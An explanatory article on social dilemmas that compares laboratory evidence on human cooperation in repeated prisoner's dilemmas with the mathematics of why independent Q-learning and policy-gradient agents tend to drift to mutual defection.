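# Why independent reinforcement-learning agents fail to cooperate in social dilemmas, and how human players differ

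## Social dilemmas, repeated play and independent learning

In a social dilemma, each participant gains by acting selfishly, but all end up worse off if everyone does so. Fishing fleets that share one stock face this problem, as do farmers who pump from the same groundwater. In *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) describe social dilemmas as a tension between individual and collective rationality.

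Economists have had volunteers play simplified social dilemmas since the 1970s, and computer scientists have tested learning programs in them since at least the 1990s. Reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to maximise reward, often settle on mutual defection when each is rewarded only for its own results. People often cooperate, though only under certain conditions.

In this literature, cooperating means only doing what benefits the players as a group. Two shops that both keep their prices high are cooperating in this sense, at their customers' expense.

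### The prisoner's dilemma

The best-known social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version in *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), police hold two suspects in separate cells, with enough evidence to jail each for one year. They offer both the same deal: a suspect who testifies while the other stays silent goes free, and the silent one serves three years. If both testify, both serve two years. Testifying shortens a suspect's sentence by a year whatever the other does, so two suspects who both see this will testify and serve two years each, instead of the one year each would have served if both had stayed silent.

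In experiments, points that convert into money replace the years in prison. Staying silent is called cooperation (C) and testifying is called defection (D). The table gives the row player's points.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 40 | S = 12 |
| **Player defects** | T = 50 | P = 25 |

T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, and S the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector. These numbers come from *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011), which also reports versions with R = 32 and R = 48. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) later had learning algorithms play the same games.

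In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the co-player does. Defecting earns 50 instead of 40 if the co-player cooperates, and 25 instead of 12 if the co-player defects. Both players therefore defect and get 25 each, although they would get 40 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here, meaning the only combination of choices from which no player gains by changing alone.

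Any payoffs with T > R > P > S produce this structure. Researchers usually also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating. In this game, taking turns would average 31 points a round, compared with 40 for mutual cooperation.

### What repetition changes

When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can punish the other in later rounds for defecting. In theory, this does not sustain cooperation if the players know how many rounds there will be. Both defect in the last round because no punishment can follow. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experimenters therefore end the game at random. After each round, a computer continues the game with probability δ, which the players know.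 At δ = 0.75, a game lasts four rounds on average. A complete game against the same partner, from the first round to the random end, is called a supergame.

For a player who cares only about expected points, the random ending is equivalent to an endless game in which each round counts δ times as much as the one before, which is why δ is also called the discount factor.

Suppose now that both players follow grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. Continued cooperation is worth R / (1 − δ). Defecting today brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP / (1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

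δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (50 − 40) / (50 − 25) = 0.40.

At δ = 0.75, cooperating earns a total of 160 points and defecting earns 125, so a player who expects grim trigger from the other side should cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that the threshold for δ falls from 0.72 to 0.08 when R, the reward for mutual cooperation, rises from 32 to 48.

Mutual defection is still stable. Cooperating once with a partner who always defects earns 12 instead of 25 and does not change the partner's later choices, so the best reply is to defect in every round, whatever the value of δ. A group can therefore stay in a defecting norm, where everyone defects and no one gains by changing alone, even when a cooperative norm would be just as stable and give much higher payoffs.

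Many other equilibria lie between these two. The folk theorems, a family of results in game theory, show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs that give each of them more than they could secure alone. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of the laboratory evidence, repeats the complaint that such a theory makes no sharp predictions, and quotes the economist Jean Tirole, who called the multiplicity of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". Theory predicts defection below the threshold, but above it we have to observe the players to learn whether they reach 40 points a round or 25.

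### Rules for answering the last round

A strategy for a repeated game can depend on all previous rounds, but much of the research concentrates on memory-one strategies, which depend only on the last round. That round has four possible outcomes, and a strategy specifies whether to cooperate or defect after each, so there are sixteen such strategies, leaving aside the opening move. Three of them come up often. In the table, the first letter is the player's own last move and the second is the co-player's.

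| Previous round | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger | Win-stay-lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | C | C | C |
| CD | D | D | D |
| DC | C | D | D |
| DD | D | D | C |

Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift all start with cooperation. A tit-for-tat player copies the co-player's last move. A grim-trigger player also needs to remember only the last round, because its own defection in one round makes it defect in the next. A win-stay-lose-shift player repeats its move after a good payoff (T or R) and switches after a bad one (P or S), so it cooperates exactly when both players made the same move in the previous round.

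The rules lead to the same behavior while everyone cooperates, but to different behavior after a mistake. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by accident, the two then take turns defecting on each other indefinitely. Two grim-trigger players never cooperate again after such a mistake. Two win-stay-lose-shift players both defect in the following round, then return to cooperating because their moves matched. This forgiveness makes win-stay-lose-shift weak against a partner who always defects. The player cooperates every second round and averages 18.5 points a round, whereas steady defection would earn 25.

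A threat must also be worth carrying out. Grim trigger meets this condition because defecting is the best reply to someone who will defect for ever. Tit-for-tat generally does not, as Kasberger and colleagues note. At δ = 0.75, a player who retaliates against a tit-for-tat partner's one-off defection starts an alternation worth about 34 points a round after discounting, whereas continuing to cooperate restores 40. Win-stay-lose-shift can meet the condition, but its punishment lasts only one round, so players must be more patient for it to deter defection. A defector gains 10 points now and loses 15 in the next round, which is a net loss only if δ is above two thirds.

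### Dilemmas for larger groups

With more than two players the standard laboratory game is the public goods game. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, give each of four players 20 tokens. Each player decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to all four players, contributors or not, so the group as a whole gets back 1.6 tokens for each one it puts in. This 1.6 is the multiplier. A player who contributes g tokens earns

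20 − g + 0.4 × (total contributions of the group).

If all four players contribute everything, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A single free rider among three full contributors earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, and the contributors earn 24 each. Each token a player contributes lowers that player's own payoff by 0.6, whatever the others do, but raises the group's total by 0.6. Contributing nothing is therefore the dominant choice in a single round, as defection is in the prisoner's dilemma. But players can also cooperate partially, by contributing any amount from 0 to 20, and a player who punishes a free rider by withholding tokens also hurts the other contributors.

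With a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, pasture or irrigation system, cooperating means taking less. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, define it as a resource from which it is difficult or impossible to exclude others, and where each unit that one user takes leaves less for the rest. A renewable resource has a stock, such as the fish in the sea, and a flow, such as the new fish each year, whose size depends on the stock. A crew that lands an extra fish keeps all of it, but the smaller flow in later years affects every crew equally. As long as a user's own share of that damage is smaller than the gain, the user keeps taking, and the stock may collapse. A single crew that foresees the collapse cannot prevent it by staying in port.

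Time and place matter more in a fishery than in the prisoner's dilemma, because restraint in fishing involves many small decisions about where to go and when to stop. Leibo and colleagues introduced the term "sequential social dilemma" for games like this, in which cooperating and defecting are both long sequences of actions that an agent must learn to carry out.

### How a reinforcement learner learns

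A reinforcement learner observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. It is not told which action was right. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its policy, the rule that links states to actions, to raise its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted.

Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, does this with a table. For a memory-one player in the prisoner's dilemma the table has four rows, one for each way the last round can have gone, and two columns, one for each move. The entry Q(s, a) is the learner's current estimate of everything it will earn from now on if it makes move a in state s and plays as well as it can afterwards. After each round the learner corrects the one entry it has just used:

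new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + δ × best Q in the next state).

Here r is the payoff just received. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The discount factor δ has the same meaning as in the repeated game. It therefore corresponds to the probability of continuing in a laboratory experiment, which makes it easier to compare algorithms with people.

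Suppose a learner with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.75 and its partner have both just cooperated, and the learner values defection in that state at 100. It defects, the partner cooperates, and it receives 50. If the highest estimate in its new state is also 100, the target for the update is 50 + 0.75 × 100 = 125. The new estimate is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × 125 = 103.75, so the learner now values defecting on a cooperator slightly more. Any retaliation comes only in the next round. It lowers the value of the state after the defection, and that lower value enters the estimate for defection when the learner later defects from mutual cooperation again.

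A learner that always chose the move with the highest entry might never find out that the other move was better, so it sometimes explores by choosing at random, with probability ε. Kasberger and colleagues start ε at 1 and let it decay exponentially, so their learners choose at random at first and end by following their tables. A table that covers the last three rounds instead of one already needs 64 rows, and a simulated fishery has far too many states to list. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that estimates the values.

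Policy-gradient methods skip the step of choosing the highest entry. The policy itself is a set of probabilities, governed by adjustable parameters θ, and the method changes θ in the direction that increases expected return. Du and colleagues write that direction as

∇J(θ) = E( Q(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s) ),

where J is the expected return, π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and E is an average over the states and actions that occur under the current policy. In practice the agent acts, sees what followed, and makes each action more probable in proportion to the return that came after it. Since probabilities must sum to one, actions with high returns gain at the expense of the rest.

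### Independent learners and a shifting environment

These methods assume a single agent in a world with fixed rules. Under suitable conditions, including a finite number of states and actions, Q-learning then provably converges to the correct values. The simplest way to use it with several agents is to give each its own copy. Each copy is an independent learner, meaning it learns only from its own reward and treats the other players as part of its environment. This takes less computation than tracking every combination of the players' moves, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of players.

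The drawback is that the environment no longer has fixed rules. Perolat and colleagues, who train groups of independent deep Q-learners, acknowledge that the presence of other learners violates the algorithm's assumption of a fixed environment. For example, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.75 and a partner who plays grim trigger, cooperating after a cooperative round is worth 160 points and defecting 125. If the partner then learns to defect always, cooperating in the same state is worth 12 + 75 = 87 and defecting 100. Defecting is now better, but the learner's table still reflects the partner's old play. As the learner updates its table, its own play changes, which in turn changes the environment the partner is learning from.

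An independent learner can still discover that defection brings retaliation, provided that its state includes the last round and its partner already retaliates. But it doesn't account for how its own behaviour shapes what the partner will learn to do. This omission may not prevent cooperation. Kasberger and colleagues took up the subject because earlier simulations had found independent Q-learners colluding on high prices.

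They also argue that a cooperation rate for algorithms is hard to interpret without a human benchmark. An experiment can give people and algorithms exactly the same payoffs and continuation probabilities, but not the same experience. Their volunteers played for about two hours and had a lifetime of dealing with other people, whereas their algorithms started from nearly uniform tables and trained for up to a billion rounds. Because both cooperation and defection are stable in so many of these games, differences between the players could affect the outcome as much as the rules do. This raises the question of when and why learners and people reach different outcomes in comparable games.

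## People in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most of the evidence on people in this game comes from students who play it on computers for small amounts of money. Dal Bó and Fréchette ran a typical experiment in 2005 and 2006 with 266 undergraduates at New York University, using the payoffs given earlier (T = 50, P = 25, S = 12, and R = 32, 40 or 48). Each session had between 12 and 20 students. They knew the payoffs and δ, which was 0.5 in some sessions and 0.75 in others, but not whom they were playing. When a supergame ended, the computer randomly paired everyone again for a new one under the same rules. Sessions lasted a little over 50 minutes and included between 23 and 77 supergames. Each point was worth 0.6 cents, and the students earned about $26 on average.

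Changing partners keeps the supergames separate. If two people stayed together for the whole session, they could carry a grudge from one supergame into the next, and the session would in effect be one long game. With 15 people in a room, some pairs do meet again, though they can't recognise each other. Some experimenters therefore use stricter schemes in which no two people meet twice. In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that the choice of scheme made no difference to what people chose in the first round of a supergame.

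Players also seem to understand the random ending. When Dal Bó asked subjects in an earlier experiment how long a supergame would last on average, the mean guesses were 1.96 rounds at δ = 0.5, where the correct answer is 2, and 3.81 rounds at δ = 0.75, where it is 4.

### What people learn from experience

In the first experiments with a random ending, raising δ, the probability of another round, increased cooperation less than expected. In 1978 Roth and Murnighan had each subject play one supergame per condition against a preset strategy. Raising δ from about 0.1 to about 0.9 increased first-round cooperation only from 19% to 36%, although cooperation is far more valuable at the higher δ. Later experimenters let people play many supergames under the same rules and found that the effect of δ depended on that experience.

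Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the raw data from 15 papers of this later kind, covering 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. Nearly three quarters of the subjects come from papers that one or both of them co-wrote, but the main results also hold in the data from the other papers. They focus on the first round of each supergame, because later choices depend on what the partner has already done. The table gives the cooperation rates that their statistical model predicts for the payoffs of the 1978 experiment.

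| First-round cooperation | δ ≈ 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ ≈ 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supergame 1 | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Supergame 7 | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Supergame 15 | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners cooperate about half the time and hardly respond to δ. By the fifteenth supergame, the gap in cooperation rates between the lowest and highest δ has grown from 13 to 61 percentage points. So people learn to defect as well as to cooperate, and they end up mostly defecting when the game is likely to end soon. An experiment that stopped after one supergame would make people look much less sensitive to δ than they become with experience.

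Players are partly learning how the other people in their session behave. Someone whose last partner opened with cooperation is 12 percentage points more likely to open the next supergame with cooperation, even though the next partner is probably a different person. If the previous supergame happened to last 15 rounds instead of five, that likelihood rises by about six points. Initial inclinations also persist to some extent. People who cooperated in the first round of the session remain 29 points more likely to cooperate later, after controlling for the payoffs, δ and their recent experience.

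### When cooperation is worth the risk

A first prediction is that cooperation should survive in games where δ is above the grim-trigger threshold (0.72, 0.40 or 0.08 in the New York games, depending on R). In the pooled data, first-round cooperation in games with δ below the threshold falls from 34% in the first supergame to 14% in the seventh. In games with δ above the threshold, it stays at about half (51% and 49%).

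That average covers very different games. In the seventh supergame, 86% of players opened with cooperation in one game above the threshold, and 5% or fewer did in another. Much of the difference is explained by S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector. In the second game, a player who did so lost eight times as much as the players could gain by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The threshold formula leaves S out because it applies to a player who is certain the partner will cooperate.

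In reality players don't know this. Suppose a player believes that the partner follows grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. The player considers the same two strategies. Against a grim-trigger partner, choosing grim trigger instead of always-defect gives up T − R in the first round and gains R − P in every later round, for a total advantage of

δ(R − P) / (1 − δ) − (T − R).

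Against a partner who always defects, choosing grim trigger costs P − S in the first round and nothing afterwards, since both players then defect. The two strategies are equally good when p times the advantage equals (1 − p) times the cost. Solving for p gives the basin of attraction of always-defect:

p* = (P − S) / [ (P − S) + (R − T) + δ(R − P) / (1 − δ) ].

A player should defect if they think the probability that their partner plays grim trigger is below p*. At δ = 0.75 and R = 40, grim trigger earns 13 points less than always defecting if the partner always defects, and 45 − 10 = 35 points more if the partner plays grim trigger, so p* = 13 / 48, or about 0.27. For R = 32 it is 0.81, and for R = 48 it is 0.16. Cooperation can be an equilibrium in all three games, but with R = 32 it makes sense only for a player who is at least 81% sure that the partner will play grim trigger. If cooperation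 cannot be an equilibrium, researchers set the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting to 1. Replacing grim trigger with tit-for-tat would not change these numbers, because the two strategies behave the same way against a partner who always cooperates or always defects.

Game theorists call cooperation risk-dominant when the basin is below one half, which means cooperating is the better choice against a partner equally likely to follow either strategy. In the pooled data, 56% of players cooperate in the first round of the seventh supergame when cooperation is risk-dominant, and 16% do when it is not. In the fifteenth, the shares are 63% and 20%. When cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, it is about as rare as in games played only once. Cooperation rates are high only when the basin is small, and a basin somewhat below one half is not enough.

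The basin also helps explain why experience matters. A player whose initial belief is close to p* can end up cooperating or defecting depending on the first few partners they meet, and their choices then shape the experience of later partners. With the payoffs of the 1978 experiment, the basin at δ = 0.5 is exactly one half, which fits the middle column of the table above, where cooperation stays near 50%. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked subjects what they expected the other player to do and found their beliefs generally accurate, with some systematic errors.

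The basin may not be the best possible measure. Another candidate is the distance between δ and the value at which cooperation becomes risk-dominant. In the existing experiments the two are so closely correlated (−0.92) that Dal Bó and Fréchette could not separate them, and they preferred the basin on theoretical grounds.

### Which strategies people use

An experimenter sees only part of a player's strategy. If two people cooperate in every round, nobody can tell whether either would have punished a defection.

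Dal Bó and Fréchette deal with this by combining each person's choices across many supergames, in a method called strategy frequency estimation. The researcher first lists candidate strategies, and then assumes that each person follows one of them throughout but makes the wrong move with some probability e. Suppose that m of a person's choices match candidate k and n do not. The probability of those choices under that candidate is (1 − e)^m × e^n. If φ(k) is the share of people who follow candidate k, the probability of observing that person's choices is

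Σ φ(k) × (1 − e)^m(k) × e^n(k),

where the sum runs over all candidates. The researcher then looks for the shares and the error rate that make everyone's choices together as probable as possible. For example, if 19 of someone's 20 choices match tit-for-tat and 17 match grim trigger, then at an error rate of 10% those choices are 81 times as probable under tit-for-tat.

The table shows the estimates for the New York experiment, next to the basin for each game.

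| δ | R | Basin of always-defect | Always-defect | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 1 | 91% | 7% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.72 | 76% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.38 | 49% | 24% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.81 | 66% | 23% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.27 | 11% | 21% | 4% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.16 | 0% | 55% | 2% |

Always-defect mostly becomes rarer as the basin shrinks, although it is more common in the game with a basin of 0.72 than in the one with a basin of 0.81. The remaining players follow other strategies among the 11 candidates the researchers included.

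Grim trigger is unusually rare here. In 15 of 17 games from several experiments, most players used always-defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger, and in 11 of the games at least 70% did. Unconditional cooperation was rare in most of the games, and win-stay-lose-shift never had a sizeable share, although it does well in computer simulations of evolution. Most people who cooperate are therefore prepared to punish defection, but many use tit-for-tat, whose threat is generally not worth carrying out.

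These estimates depend on the list of candidates. If the researcher leaves out a popular strategy, the method assigns its share to the most similar one on the list. As a check, Dal Bó and Fréchette ran another experiment in which subjects specified their strategies in advance as well as making choices round by round, and the estimates broadly agreed with those strategies. At δ = 0.75 and R = 48, 35% chose grim trigger, 30% tit-for-tat and 12% always-defect. In a simpler check that uses no error rate, five strategies (the three common ones, unconditional cooperation, and a version of tit-for-tat that starts by defecting) exactly match 84% of play after the fourth supergame, in supergames of more than one round.

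### When everyone knows the last round

When players know which round is the last, backward induction implies that selfish players should defect from the beginning. People don't do this, and earlier studies had conflicting results on whether they learn to. Selten and Stoecker found in 1986 that players began defecting earlier in the game as they gained experience, whereas Andreoni and Miller found in 1993 that they began later.

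Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed data on 340 people from five earlier studies and ran a new experiment. Subjects in the new experiment played up to 30 supergames of either four or eight rounds. Mutual cooperation always paid 51 and mutual defection 39. In the difficult version, defecting on a cooperator paid 87 (T) and cooperating with a defector paid 5 (S). In the easy version, T was 63 and S was 22, which reduced both the gain from defecting on a cooperator and the loss from cooperating with a defector.

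For a game of H rounds, the basin formula uses H − 1 in place of δ / (1 − δ). It is only a rough guide here because a player facing grim trigger would do better still by cooperating until the last round and then defecting. The researchers chose the payoffs so that the long difficult game and the short easy game have the same basin.

| Game | Basin of always-defect | First-round cooperation, supergames 1–15 | First-round cooperation, supergames 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, supergames 16–30 |
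|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 1.00 | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 0.41 | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 0.41 | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 0.19 | 80% | 88% | 3% |

People seem to cooperate more in longer games mainly because they have more rounds in which to gain from cooperation, while the loss from trusting a defector once stays the same. Many researchers had supposed that people cooperate more in these games because they cannot reason back through so many rounds. If that were the main reason, people should cooperate more in the long difficult game than in the short easy one, but Embrey and colleagues found no significant difference in how people opened these two games.

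They also explain why the earlier studies disagreed. With experience, people settle on threshold strategies, cooperating as long as the partner does up to some chosen round and then defecting until the end. In the easy eight-round game, such strategies fit 57% of play in the first supergame and 89% in the last. Beginners often defect early and then go back to cooperating, so learning to cooperate until the threshold delays the first defection on average. But the best reply to someone who plans to defect in round seven is to defect in round six, which makes the first defection come earlier. Among pairs who cooperated at the start, the most common round for the first defection became about one round earlier for every ten supergames.

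Backward induction operates in these games, but slowly. The researchers fitted a learning model to each subject and used the models to simulate much longer sessions. In simulations of the easy eight-round game, cooperation in the early rounds survived 1,000 supergames, though it was still declining. In the other three games, it soon fell below 10%.

A longer experiment with people gives some evidence that cooperation can last. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a study by Mao and colleagues in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round supergames over 20 weekdays. Players defected earlier in the supergames as they gained experience, but cooperation mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40% of the players never defected first, even when this cost them a significant amount of money.

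A few conditional cooperators can change which choices are best for other players. Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a selfish player who thinks the partner might be a conditional cooperator can have good reason to cooperate until near the end. Andreoni and Miller tested this by telling some subjects that their partner had a 50% chance of being a computer playing tit-for-tat. These subjects cooperated more than those in the other groups.

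### Kindness or calculation

People might cooperate because they care about their partner's earnings, or because they expect to earn more themselves by cooperating. In the dictator game, one person decides how much money to give to another, and many people give something. If this kindness also produced cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, generous people should cooperate more.

Dal Bó and Fréchette report that Dreber and colleagues compared subjects' generosity in the dictator game with their cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Generosity predicted cooperation only when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, so kindness may explain some of the cooperation that occurs when selfish players have no reason to cooperate. When asked about their motives, most subjects chose "earning the most points in the long run".

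Reuben and Suetens separated the motives more directly. They let players submit one choice to apply if the current round was the last and another to apply if the game might continue. Players cooperated less when the round was the last. Very few cooperated in a last round even when they knew their partner was cooperating, although someone who simply wanted to return a favour would have.

The survey found no robust effect of gender, risk aversion, patience, economics training or personality on cooperation, and the evidence on intelligence was mixed. Proto and colleagues grouped people by their scores on an IQ test and had each group play among themselves. At a high δ, the groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but only the high scorers learned to cooperate. At a lower δ, they found no such difference.

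When people play against a program whose strategy they know, they have no other person to be kind to and don't need to guess how their partner will play. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, told their subjects that they were playing a computer that followed grim trigger, and made them pass a quiz on how that strategy works. Before each choice, the screen showed the computer's move for that round. With T = 120, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 15, the threshold for δ is (120 − 75) / (120 − 30) = 0.5. A player who wants the most points should cooperate in every round if δ is above 0.5 and defect in every round if it is below.

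The subjects were 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, and 149 online workers. Each played 24 supergames, four at each of six values of δ between 0.1 and 0.7, and the best plan was to cooperate in eight of them. Among the students, first-round cooperation rose from about 10% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7. Using the estimates in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, Duffy and colleagues calculate that the corresponding rates between two people would be 16% and 63%, even after 25 supergames. People therefore respond strongly to the future value of cooperation when no other person benefits from it. They also respond more sharply than they do with human partners, as one would expect if uncertainty about the partner normally weakens the response.

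But people do not calculate well. Only two of the 100 students and one of the 149 online workers made the best choice every time. In further laboratory sessions in 2025, with δ up to 0.85, only 3% of subjects did. At δ = 0.4, more than half of each of the original groups opened with cooperation, although defection paid more. At δ = 0.7, about a quarter of the students still opened with defection, although they had no reason to fear being exploited.

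Some of the mistakes are hard to explain by any sensible motive. Once a subject defected, the computer defected for the rest of the supergame, so a subject who went back to cooperating earned 15 points instead of 30 and gained nothing later. About half of the subjects in both original groups made this mistake at least once. It became less common with practice but did not disappear.

A different mistake became more common. Some subjects cooperated for a few rounds and then defected, apparently because they felt the game was due to end. Among the students, this happened in 10% of supergames in the first half of the session and 14% in the second. The chance of ending is the same after every round, so if cooperation is the better choice in round one, it still is in round four. In a game between two people, the same move would look like distrust or a slip, but here the subject knew that the computer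 would go on cooperating.

Duffy and colleagues also gave participants a seven-question test of whether they check answers that are tempting but wrong. High scorers earned more and made fewer of the pointless returns to cooperation. Among low scorers, those who described themselves as patient cooperated more, although patience is irrelevant in a game that ends within minutes. In an earlier version of the paper (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021), students who described themselves as altruistic or as inclined to return favours did not cooperate significantly more.

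People also cooperate too often with a machine, so cooperation when δ is low is weak evidence of kindness. Calculation explains how cooperation changes with the payoffs and δ much better than it explains individual choices.

People are not usually told exactly what a program will do. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024), people played online against learning algorithms without knowing the algorithms' exact strategies. Some of the algorithms imitated human play and others maximised profit. The type of opponent affected how much people cooperated, and a theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted their choices better when the algorithm maximised profit.

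## Why policy-gradient learners drift to mutual defection

People who are new to the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate about half the time, and with experience they cooperate more or less often depending on the payoffs and δ. Two policy-gradient learners can also start out cooperating half the time, but they usually end up in mutual defection, even in games where most experienced people cooperate.

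The reason is easiest to see in a version of the game called the donation game. Each player either cooperates, which means losing c to give the co-player a larger benefit b, or defects, which changes neither player's payoff. With b = 3 and c = 1, T is 3, R is 2, P is 0 and S is −1. At δ = 0.9 the basin of attraction of always-defect is only 0.06, so cooperating is less risky here than in any of the New York games.

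### The first update

Suppose that two learners remember only the previous round and cooperate with probability 0.5 in every state. After a round of mutual cooperation, a learner's expected payoff from its next move is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 points if it cooperates and 1.5 if it defects. Whichever it chooses, its partner will still cooperate with probability 0.5 in the round after that. The learner can therefore expect one point a round from then on, a discounted total of 9 points.

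| Move | This round | All later rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 9 | 9.5 |
| Defect | 1.5 | 9 | 10.5 |

The later rounds are worth the same after either move, so cooperating is worse by exactly c. The same is true in the other three states and at any δ. Raising δ to 0.99, for example, would raise the value of the later rounds from 9 points to 99 for both moves.

The policy gradient turns this difference into a change of behaviour. Let x be the probability of cooperating in state s, and let a parameter θ control it through x = 1 / (1 + e^−θ). The effect of θ on the expected return J is

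∂J/∂θ = d(s) × x(1 − x) × [ Q(s, C) − Q(s, D) ],

where d(s) measures how often the players reach that state. The first two factors are positive and the bracket equals −1, so θ falls in every state, for both learners.

Later updates favor defection slightly less. As both learners defect more, mutual defection becomes the most common state, and the probability of cooperating falls fastest after it. Each learner therefore becomes a little more likely to cooperate after its partner cooperates than after its partner defects, which gives the partner some reason to cooperate. With these payoffs, the effect is too small to reverse the decline in cooperation.

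Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, study simpler learners that have a single probability of cooperating and ignore the previous round. Cooperating always lowers such a learner's own payoff by c and never changes what its partner does later. They prove that, on average, a population of these learners converges to pure defection from any starting distribution, whether partners stay together or change every round.

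Learners may avoid mutual defection if two players stay together only after both have cooperated. Cooperating then helps a learner keep a cooperative partner, so it has some future value even though no partner responds to it directly. This benefit exists only if players differ enough in how often they cooperate, because otherwise a new partner is as good as the old one.

### When one more cooperative move pays

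With a fixed partner, cooperation can pay only if the partner responds to it. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability p after the learner cooperates and with probability q after the learner defects. One more cooperative move costs c now and raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by p − q. It pays only if

δ·b·(p − q) > c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, p − q must exceed 1 / 2.7, or about 0.37. This difference is 0 at the random start and for a partner who always cooperates, and 1 for a partner who plays tit-for-tat.

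If the learner is also responsive, the partner's extra cooperation may lead the learner to cooperate more two rounds later. The learner then again gives up c for an expected return of δ·b·(p − q), which changes the size of the net gain or loss but not its sign.

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) derives this condition without discounting for reactive strategies, which depend only on the partner's last move and so consist of just p and q. The gradients for p and q share the factor b·r − c, where r is the partner's p − q. A learner therefore raises both p and q if r is above c/b, and lowers both if r is below it.

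So the learners' starting strategies strongly affect whether they learn to cooperate. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2019) also studies learners that respond to the partner's last move. In its model, any pair that learns full cooperation would also have learned it if they had started closer to tit-for-tat. When R is barely higher than the average of T and S, almost no starting point leads to cooperation.

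Random play is a poor start for Q-learners as well. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) note that if both players choose at random in every state, the only policy consistent with the resulting values is always-defect. They also prove that Q-learners can still learn to cooperate if their initial estimates are optimistic enough.

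### Why learners rarely become responsive enough

Learners drift to defection partly because immediate rewards are easier to learn from than delayed ones. A cooperative move lowers the learner's payoff by c at once, in every state and against every partner. It raises the payoff only a round later, and only if the partner is responsive. If the partner's p − q is 0.5, a cooperative move adds 1.5 points on average to the next round's payoff before discounting. But in any single case the learner receives either 3 points or nothing from the partner, and it may have received the 3 points anyway, so it needs many games to detect the average gain.

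But learners fail even without this noise. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) gave memory-one learners the exact gradient instead of an estimate. They split 1,000 learners with random initial strategies into 500 permanent pairs. The payoff was 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and each game lasted 10,000 rounds on average. Across 100 such populations, the average payoff ended up only slightly above 1, though a few pairs did learn to cooperate.

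A second problem is that learners can stop responding to their partners' moves. Suppose one learner starts with tit-for-tat and the other cooperates with probability 0.5 in every state. The second learner faces a partner with p − q = 1, so one more cooperative move gains it 2.7 − 1 = 1.7 points, and it starts to cooperate more. The tit-for-tat player faces a partner with p − q = 0, whose moves don't depend on its own. Cooperating only loses it points, so it starts to cooperate less after its partner cooperates, which weakens its partner's incentive to cooperate. If its own p − q falls below 0.37, its partner will also do better by defecting.

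The tit-for-tat player makes this mistake because it is an independent learner, so its gradient leaves out how a change in its own play would affect what its partner learns. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) point out that an agent's actions affect what its co-players observe and therefore how they update their policies. Methods that add this effect to the gradient can lead to cooperation.

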